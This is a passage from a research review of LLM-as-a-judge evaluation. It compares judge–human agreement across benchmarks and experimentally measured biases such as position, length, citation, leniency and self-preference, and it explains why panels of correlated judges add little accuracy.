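| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 23.7 points | 20.9 points | 2.8 points |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 10.2 points | 8.8 points | 1.4 points |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench, chance correction accounts for nearly the whole gap between raw agreement and κ. On MT-Bench it accounts for less than half, and the rest most likely comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes and κ apparently includes.

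The original MT-Bench study supports this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement between GPT-4 and people with ties included. With chance agreement at one third, that gives a κ of 0.49, close to the best judges in the 2026 study. The 63% agreement between people gives a κ of about 0.44, which is also the average of the 21 judges. The low κ on MT-Bench therefore mostly reflects how hard it is for any two raters to agree on what counts as a tie, rather than judges being worse than people. The original study also recorded ties differently for people and GPT-4. A person voted for a tie when the answers seemed equally good, whereas GPT-4 also received a tie when it changed its choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

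Raw agreement without ties suits a team that discards close comparisons, but a team that counts "no difference" as a result needs the κ that includes ties.

### Judge rankings on different benchmarks

The best judge on one benchmark may be a poor choice for another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

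Some of this movement is probably noise. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 in κ on average. The standard error of each κ is about 0.015 even when the 2,391 comparisons are treated as independent, which they aren't because they all come from the same 80 questions. The MT-Bench ranking can therefore distinguish the best judges from the worst, but not much more.

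The same judges score from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, which shows progress that does not show up on MT-Bench. Three successive OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. If the human voters agree with each other at only about 0.44, a judge that gets better at finding the right answer has little room to rise on MT-Bench. MT-Bench measures whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether it can tell which answer is correct, so a team that needs a judge of factual accuracy would learn little from MT-Bench.

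### Repeatable judges with position bias

Norman and colleagues also had most of the judges grade the same pairs three to five times, with the answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 on MT-Bench, and swapping the answers changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs. Both would have rated among the best judges if repeatability were the only test.

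Order mattered much less for the strongest judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts on fewer than 4% of pairs on either benchmark, and both did so less often on JudgeBench, the harder one. Most judges changed their verdicts more often there, and the average rate rose from 10% to 17%.

The researchers define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in first position, counting both orders. They report a score of 0.192 for Qwen, which changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the order was reversed. A pair with a consistent verdict gives each position one win, so, leaving ties aside, these changes could move the first position's share by at most 9.5 percentage points, about half the reported score. The published values look more like the difference between the two positions' win rates. If so, nearly all of Qwen's changed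 verdicts favoured the same position.

Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its position bias is near zero. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020, but it changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, almost as often as Qwen. Its changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Some were probably ordinary variation between runs, since MiniMax was also the least repeatable judge on MT-Bench. In their proposed validation protocol, Norman and colleagues therefore ask teams to measure repeatability and position bias together.

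### The spread across tasks

MT-Bench covers general chat, so it doesn't show how well judges do on other tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human ratings. The collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to the JudgeBench above. The tasks ranged from judging grammar and translations to rating the safety of medical answers.

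GPT-4o had the highest average scores, with a κ of 0.28 for category labels (tied with Llama 3.1 70B) and a rank correlation of 0.50 for graded ratings, but its scores varied very widely across datasets. Its κ for six of the datasets is listed below, with a human figure that compares individual raters with the pooled verdict of all raters. Some datasets lack the human figure.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | GPT-4o | Human raters |
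|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (natural) | Which answer follows the instruction | 0.84 | – |
| QAGS | Whether a summary is consistent with its source | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Inferential strategies | Type of reasoning used | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Topical Chat | Quality of dialogue replies | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Medical-safety | Safety of medical exchanges | 0.01 | – |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

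How hard a task is for humans explains only part of this. People agreed fully about inferential strategies, yet GPT-4o scored only 0.42. On the safety datasets, models also often refused to rate the material or wrote an explanation instead. The researchers replaced these invalid responses with random ratings, which pull agreement towards zero. Random ratings can't explain the clearly negative κ on DICES, though, so the judge and the raters did tend to disagree there.

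These models are now at least two generations old, so the absolute numbers are out of date. The researchers also told them not to explain their answers, though asking for step-by-step reasoning brought no consistent improvement. The variation between tasks is still a good reason not to apply an agreement figure from one task to another.

Agreement varies similarly within healthcare alone. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The low values came mainly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts graded on several dimensions. Correlation measures only whether the judge and the expert rank answers similarly, so a judge that scores every answer one point higher than the expert would correlate perfectly with the expert without ever giving the same score.

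Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model's graded ratings correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. Their comparison averages over datasets that differ in much more than the raters' expertise. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares experts and crowd workers on the same summaries and finds the opposite for coherence, relevance and consistency, where two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed far better with the experts. On consistency, Krippendorff's α between Gemma 3 and the experts was 0.65, while the crowd's α with the experts was −0.35, worse than chance. On fluency, both the judges and the crowd had negative agreement with the experts. When a judge disagrees with crowd workers, its rating may therefore be the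 more accurate one.

### Judges against specialists

The best-known warning about using LLM judges for specialist work is *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each of 25 questions from its own field, each group chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Telling it to act as an expert raised these figures to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

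All of these agreement rates are low, given that 50% is expected by chance. An agreement of 68% corresponds to a κ of about 0.36, and 75% to 0.50. The expert prompt's gain of four percentage points is also less impressive than it looks, because it may come from a single question out of 25.

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and ketogenic diets. GPT-4's explanations tended to miss such dangers and focused on whether the answer followed the instructions. It also treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred a short answer that a patient could absorb.

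Newer judges have come much closer to specialists, at least on questions with a correct answer. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, collected 3,800 exam-style medical questions with answers from five models. Ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. On the core set of 200 questions that all ten rated, the best of nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a κ of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus. Individual physicians averaged 0.71 with the consensus of the other nine.

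In computer architecture, Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *QUARCH*, had 11 experts grade 925 free-text answers from ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the same answers with the reference solutions and matched the expert consensus in 89.4% of cases. The experts needed a third grader to settle 84 answers, so the first two agreed on 90.9%. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, but its table of verdicts supports these.)

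In that table, the judge passed 453 of the 504 answers that the experts found correct and failed 374 of the 421 that they found wrong, giving a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.89. Both κ and Youden's J are 0.79. The judge's errors in the two directions nearly cancel, so its overall pass rate is 54.1%, against the experts' 54.5%. By the formula of Dorner and colleagues, a judge this closely correlated with the experts could make each expert label worth up to 2.6 labels, compared with 1.5 in the running example. However, these figures pool ten models of very different ability, and the judge may do worse on any single model's answers.

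These results differ from those of 2024 for at least two reasons, which the studies don't separate. The judges are better, and the tasks are easier to judge because a clinical fact or a cache calculation has a correct answer, which is often not true of a choice between two dietary plans. Comparisons of several judges on the same material show that agreement depends on the model. In the German study, κ ranged from 0.33 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.69 for Gemini 3 Flash.

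Research ideas are harder to judge because no reference answer exists. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on six dimensions, including novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced them. The correlation between the LLM judges' scores and the experts' scores rose with the strength of the judge, from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. Soundness was the hardest dimension for the experts and for every judge.

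A judge's overall agreement with experts can hide a bias toward its own answers. In the German study, five of the judges had also written answers, and four of them gave their own answers pass rates 8 to 16 points higher than judges from other model families gave those answers. This compares judges only with each other, so it doesn't establish how far either group's ratings were from the physicians'.

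Physicians also declined to judge answers when they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained on 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, and seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.5% of cases. Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions from their agreement figures. The close match between judge and physicians therefore covers only the cases that physicians were willing to judge, but a team using the judge would receive equally firm verdicts on the rest.

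### Why averaged ratings flatter a judge

In the German results, the judge's κ of 0.69 should be compared with the 0.71 between a physician and the consensus of the other nine, which puts the judge slightly below the physicians. Pairs of individual physicians had an average κ of only 0.61, so using that figure instead would make the judge appear to outperform them. The same physicians scored 0.10 higher when compared with a consensus than with one colleague.

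Any rater tends to agree better with the average or majority vote of several people than with one person, because individual quirks and slips partly cancel out. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, give this as the likely reason their judge agreed better with the average of three human ratings than the raters did with each other.

For numerical scores, it's possible to estimate the size of the advantage. Suppose that each expert's score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and that the scores of any two experts have a correlation of r. A further expert of the same skill would then have an expected correlation with the average of k experts of

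r · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) )

For the research ideas, r is 0.57 and k is 3, so a fourth expert's expected correlation with the average of the three is 0.67. If GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 is its correlation with that average, it is less reliable than a fourth expert would be. If 0.59 is instead the average of its correlations with each expert, it is about as reliable as one of them.

The correction matters in both directions in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots. Two experts and two LLM judges scored how far each response soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. Across these three qualities, the judges' κ with the average of the two experts was between 0.63 and 0.72. The study itself warns against reading this as the judges outperforming people. Using κ as a rough stand-in for the correlation, the formula gives these values for a third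 expert:

| Quality | Two experts with each other | Expected for a third expert against their average |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The judges scored below the third expert on soothing and reframing. On endorsing, they scored 0.63 and 0.65, well above the expected 0.48, but the experts' own figure of 0.40 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

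The same caution applies when a judge's agreement with experts falls "within the human range". In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and three LLM judges graded proposed laws. The judge agreed with the experts' combined labels on whether a submission was valid with a κ of 0.82, while κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge therefore only equalled the least consistent pair, even though combined labels are easier to agree with than a single expert's.

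The computer architecture figures also compare unlike things. The 90.9% is agreement between two individuals, while the judge's 89.4% is agreement with a majority. If two experts graded each answer first, they each matched the final majority in 95.5% of cases on average, because whenever they disagreed, one of them was in the majority. That figure is inflated because each expert's own vote helps form the majority. A fair benchmark would leave that vote out, as Philipp and colleagues did.

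Even without averaging, a judge can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other by siding with the majority, as the first section explained. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts on each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. A judge that always sided with the majority would produce about the same two rates if 70% of experts favoured the same report in every pair. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%, so the two rates may not actually differ.

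### What expert disagreement conceals

Disagreement between experts limits how often even a perfect judge can agree with them. In the GDPval study, experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If each comparison has a better answer and experts err independently, each expert picks that answer about 82% of the time, so a judge that was always right would agree with an individual expert only 82% of the time. It would agree with the majority of three experts 92% of the time, so extra labels on each comparison make it easier to tell a very good judge from a mediocre one.

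This calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, even though experts sometimes hold different and equally defensible views. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam, in which three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers. Where the marking rules settled both aspects of the grade, all 29 graders agreed well, with an α of 0.75. Where the rules left the quality of legal reasoning to the examiner, two examiners graded one way and the third another, and 22 of the 26 LLM judges gave grades in or near the range of the first two.

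The study treats both readings as coherent, and three examiners are too few to establish which one prevails in the profession. The judges' near-unanimity does not prove the third examiner wrong, since the models may have converged because they learned from similar material. A team that picks the judge with the highest agreement will adopt the majority's reading without deciding to. An average agreement score would hide this because the disagreement is concentrated in one kind of question.

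A judge can also match the human level of agreement while making errors of its own. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) classified how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. One task was to decide whether the chatbot had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had a κ of 0.52 with an expert, and two experts had a κ of 0.54 with each other. The researchers took this as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone, but when both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 45% of the time.

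The experts agreed with each other on those cases, so human disagreement can't explain the judge's mismatches. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four categories into two, claim kept or claim given up, the judge's agreement with the experts' shared verdicts rose to 85%. The judge apparently differs from the experts on where maintaining a claim ends and softening it begins. Reporting results separately for cases with and without expert agreement is an easy way to find such problems, provided that at least two experts label each case.

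### Are human labels the right standard?

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that human labels are too unreliable to validate judges, because people disagree with each other, overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. The researchers propose measuring a judge's consistency instead, which requires no labels. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares six answers in every possible pair and in both orders. One score counts the pairs in which the judge's preference changes when the order is swapped. The other counts how many verdicts would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a ranking in which, if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

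By the first measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs. Human raters were inconsistent more often, on 33% of pairs in complex tasks. On average, 6.5 of their 30 verdicts per question would have had to change to produce a consistent ranking.

Consistency is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it can't replace labels. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures, because length doesn't depend on the order in which the answers appear and always yields a consistent ranking. Feng and colleagues answer this kind of objection by showing that, across 13 models, their scores correlate at about 0.8 with results on LLMBar and at almost 0.9 with RewardBench 2. But LLMBar relies on human labels, so this evidence that consistency tracks quality depends on the kind of label the method is meant to replace.

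Their case against human raters also relies on some of the least favourable figures. The 63% agreement they cite from MT-Bench includes ties, and without ties it was 81%. Those raters judged general chatbot answers, where taste plays a large part. The German physicians began with two ratings for most answers and had a third physician rate the unresolved ones, which left only 2% of answers without a majority verdict. The argument is stronger for open-ended preferences than for questions of fact.

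Bavaresco and colleagues worry that people and LLM judges may agree because they share the same biases, in which case their agreement overstates the quality of both. Labels that don't depend on opinion, such as answers to mathematics problems, avoid this, but few professional tasks have them.

Some disagreement between human graders disappears once they agree on what they are grading. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) built a chat-based oral exam and used it in a small university course. One model interviewed the student while another, hidden from view, updated the grade after each message. After the course, Claude Fable 5 regraded the finished transcripts on the same four-level scale. It matched the original grade in only 35% of 40 attempts. The original grader had given the top grade 20 times, and Claude gave it twice.

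Both graders in that comparison were language models, so the 35% doesn't measure agreement with experts. The choice of model explained little of the difference. When GPT-5.2, which had produced the original grades, read the finished transcripts, it agreed with Claude on 65% of them and with its own earlier grades on only about a third. Grading message by message had made it too generous, apparently because it gave students credit for points the interviewer had drawn out of them.

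Challen and Zilles then graded ten of the transcripts themselves without seeing the machine's grades, and agreed with each other on six. They traced part of the disagreement to how they combined marks for separate parts of the exam. The stated rule was to use the mark for the weakest part, but averaging the marks gives a different grade. Applying one rule to both sets of marks halved the disagreement. The rest came from how strictly each of them limited credit to what the student had said unprompted.

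## Controlled experiments on judge bias

Agreement studies show how often a judge disagrees with experts, but rarely why. Long answers are often better, and a judge's own model family may write the best ones, so a preference for either can look like good judgment. Controlled experiments separate these preferences from good judgment by keeping an answer's content fixed, changing one feature that shouldn't matter, such as its position in the prompt, and counting how many verdicts change.

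The count of changed verdicts needs a baseline, because some judges change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts this way on one set of questions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes caused by repetition alone. If swapping two answers changes 15% of verdicts and repetition changes 9%, the excess is 6 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 points.

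Their study gives the most direct comparison of old and new judges. They ran the same prompts on two models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each pair had one answer known or labeled as better, and they applied some of the changes to each answer in turn. Testing both answers matters because a judge that penalizes padding would look perfect if only the worse answer were padded.

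### Order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for two answers to each MT-Bench question and showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% and its inconsistent verdicts leaned towards the second answer, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

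The newest judges do much better. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 points for the five from 2026.

Other recent experiments still find large order effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot replies, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges without a detectable order preference in both test conditions. Most of the others favoured the version shown second.

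Some of these judges are older, and the reversal rates include ordinary variation between runs. How close the answers are probably matters too. Zheng and colleagues noted that even people found their pairs hard to tell apart. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Across most of the tests, these models changed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A judge may therefore show no position bias on easy pairs, but when two versions are nearly equal in quality, its verdict may still depend on their order. Teams often care about these close comparisons.

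Position bias also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared machine-written summaries and gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for one. Yet Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found almost no order preference in the same model when it compared short factual answers. Norman and colleagues found the most position bias in small and cheap models, but a team can't use that ranking to predict how its own judge will behave on its own task.

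### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased copy above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Newer judges have shown the opposite bias, against padding. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five of the 2026 judges shifted their verdicts against it often enough to count as biased, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Many readers would also dislike the padding, but the prompt told the judges to ignore length, so a team that relied on that instruction would not get a comparison that ignores length.

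Padding is also relatively easy to recognize. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that separates a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. In another 25, the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that assesses only quality should prefer the longer answer in the second group but not in the first. Three judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the pairs in the second group, but they also preferred the elaboration without new facts in the first, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where 0 means no preference.

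Xu and colleagues found the same distinction in GPT-4o-mini. It marked down obvious filler, but when two answers had equal content, it always preferred the more elaborate one and always preferred the one with formatting. They then built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, measured each answer's quality by its number of true statements, and added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of quality. Fifteen judges compared every pair. Ranking the answers by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts recovered an average of 56% of the five best answers. The figure was 100% for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and most other strong models, although each of these judged only one to three sets.

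Length bias has declined more in the best judges than in the cheap ones that teams are likely to run on thousands of outputs.

### Citations, tone and other marks of authority

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, made two copies of the same answer and added source titles, citation markers and retrieved snippets to one. The underlying answers were identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. On 200 pairs made from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles, GPT-5.5 chose the cited copy in 86% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47%. When the researchers tested the elements separately, source labels alone had a strong effect, but neither extra length nor the evidence text alone could account for the preference for the cited copy.

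Lukassen and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction. When they added an invented citation (a book, web address or quotation) to one answer, current judges tended to favor that answer less. This lowered accuracy only when the better answer had the citation. The typical decision model picked the right answer in 66% of the original pairs, in 81% when the worse answer had the citation, and in 41% when the better one did.

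The kind of citation may explain the contradiction. Zhao and colleagues added the sort of material a retrieval system normally displays, whereas the citations in the other study were fake and some were implausible. A judge is arguably right to discount an implausible source, and Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle whether this is a bias. Either way, it is hard to use these judges to fairly compare a system that displays its sources with one that doesn't.

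Emotional tone also remains a problem. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the 2026 judges reacted at least as strongly as those from 2024. Rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify part of the reaction. But a claim that most people preferred an answer, or a famous model's name attached to it, no longer swayed any of the 2026 judges enough to count as a bias.

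### Leniency towards wrong answers

Zheng and colleagues reported an early example of leniency in their 2023 study. They showed GPT-4 wrong answers to ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, and it accepted them in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. Asking it to work out its own solution first reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced them to 3.

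The largest effect comes from a task without a single correct answer. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, summarises a study in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged one another's feedback. The judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, giving a Youden's J of about 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected more valid feedback than any other judge. Under the earlier formulas, specificity this low inflates the scores of weak systems most.

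LLM judges can also be lenient on errors that researchers introduce deliberately. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 constructed science answers against lists of ten required elements. It gave credit for 10.4% of the missing elements and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

Papers often report leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful passes, meaning wrong answers it accepted. In *SLMJury* (2026), that share was 60% to 65% for the three best small judges. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, wrongful passes outnumbered wrongful fails three to one, and about two to one for the strongest judges. These shares depend on the test set as well as the judge, since a set with more wrong answers offers more chances to accept one, but they are still useful for comparing judges on the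 same set. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), nine recent judges were all between 94% and 98% accurate at grading answers as correct or incorrect, but wrongful passes made up 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and only 39% of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

A reference answer can make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge graded answers to legal questions that had official answers. It failed 15% of the answers that people accepted and passed only 3% of those they rejected. Many of the answers it wrongly failed were accurate but less specific than the official answer.

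LLM judges can also give credit to some text that has no merit, so a high score deserves extra suspicion when the system being scored was trained or tuned against a judge.

### Self-preference

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a model solves 90% of a set of problems and its rival solves 60%, a perfect judge would prefer the first model's answers most of the time, even if that judge is the first model. Zheng and colleagues faced this problem in 2023. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether this was self-preference.

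One solution is to use questions with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in maths, factual knowledge and programming, then looked only at pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But in the few pairs where its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but on maths and factual questions they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

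Favouritism could explain that 86%, but so could the judge's ignorance of the right answer. A model that got a problem wrong is likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges choose their own wrong answers out of self-preference or merely out of confusion. The experiment replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the judge compare it with the right answer. A judge that is merely confused should choose the other model's wrong answer as often as its own. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and those of other models 34%, a self-preference of 20 points. Llama 3.1 70B showed no self-preference, giving its own wrong answers 28% and those of other models 30%.

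Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% was concentrated in certain models, notably the larger Qwen2.5 models, and certain tasks, including factual multiple-choice questions. The 20-point figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 examples, so the average is more trustworthy than the results for single models.

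A judge might prefer its own wrong answer to another model's because it better matches the judge's faulty reasoning, regardless of who wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The findings held, though with more uncertainty. The control is weaker for open-ended tasks, where they had to rely on other language models to decide which answer was worse. The method in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has the same weakness because it subtracts the verdicts of neutral judges from a judge's scores for its own answers.

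The models in these experiments mostly date from 2024. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones on a task that removes writing style. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. But most judges also gave Kimi's selections high scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

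When they then added a label, the same selection scored about 0.4 points higher if the prompt called it "your own selection" than if it attributed the selection to "another language model". All ten judges showed this difference, whether the label was true or false. The experiment contained no prose, so it can't rule out that judges favour prose in their own style, but it does give a good reason to remove every sign of authorship from what a judge reads.

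Asking the judge to reason at length before its verdict is a less reliable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the judge's preference for its own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results with the control in place, and self-preference often rose in Qwen models.

The German medical study, in which several judges rated their own answers higher than other judges did, had no control of this kind. Part of that gap could come from questions on which the same model made a mistake in its answer and repeated it when judging.

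### Why a panel of judges adds little

A majority vote of several judges can cancel out their individual quirks, but only if the judges make different mistakes. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote when each judge is right 80% of the time, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.4 between the errors of any two judges.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.4 |
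|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 9 | 98% | 84% |

The second column of results uses a standard statistical model of correlated votes, the beta-binomial, and 0.4 is a realistic value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

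effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

However many judges of this kind a team adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets and a set of pairwise preferences, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

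Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict may be a defensible reading that several models share. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, since a team needs labels to find out which judge is best. The same limitation applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which found that the median of three LLM judges never beat the most accurate judge in its main comparison. Kohli points out that a panel can still outperform its average member, so it gives a team without labels some protection against picking a bad judge.

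Polling the same model repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With one, three and five votes, the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar was 46%, 48% and 48%. This model was less accurate than chance, so a majority vote would have lowered its accuracy if the votes had been independent. The juries' overall results on LLMBar are better evidence of the correlation's effect. Calculations assuming independence typically missed the juries' accuracy by 8 points, while those that included the correlation missed it by less than 1 point.

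When judges share a known bias, changing the voting rule can reduce error more than adding votes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), which studied feedback on student programs, found that a single judge's estimate of how much of a model's feedback was valid could be off by 17.6 points. A majority vote reduced this only to 14.8, while a "minority veto", which rejected any feedback that at least 4 of the 14 judges flagged, reduced it to 2.8. The veto worked because almost all of the judges' errors were accepting invalid feedback, so a few objections were more informative than many approvals. With strict judges the same rule would reject good work, and the right number of objections depends on the judges and the task. Using human labels to model each judge's error rates reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but required about 200 hours of annotation.

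### Replacing the judge

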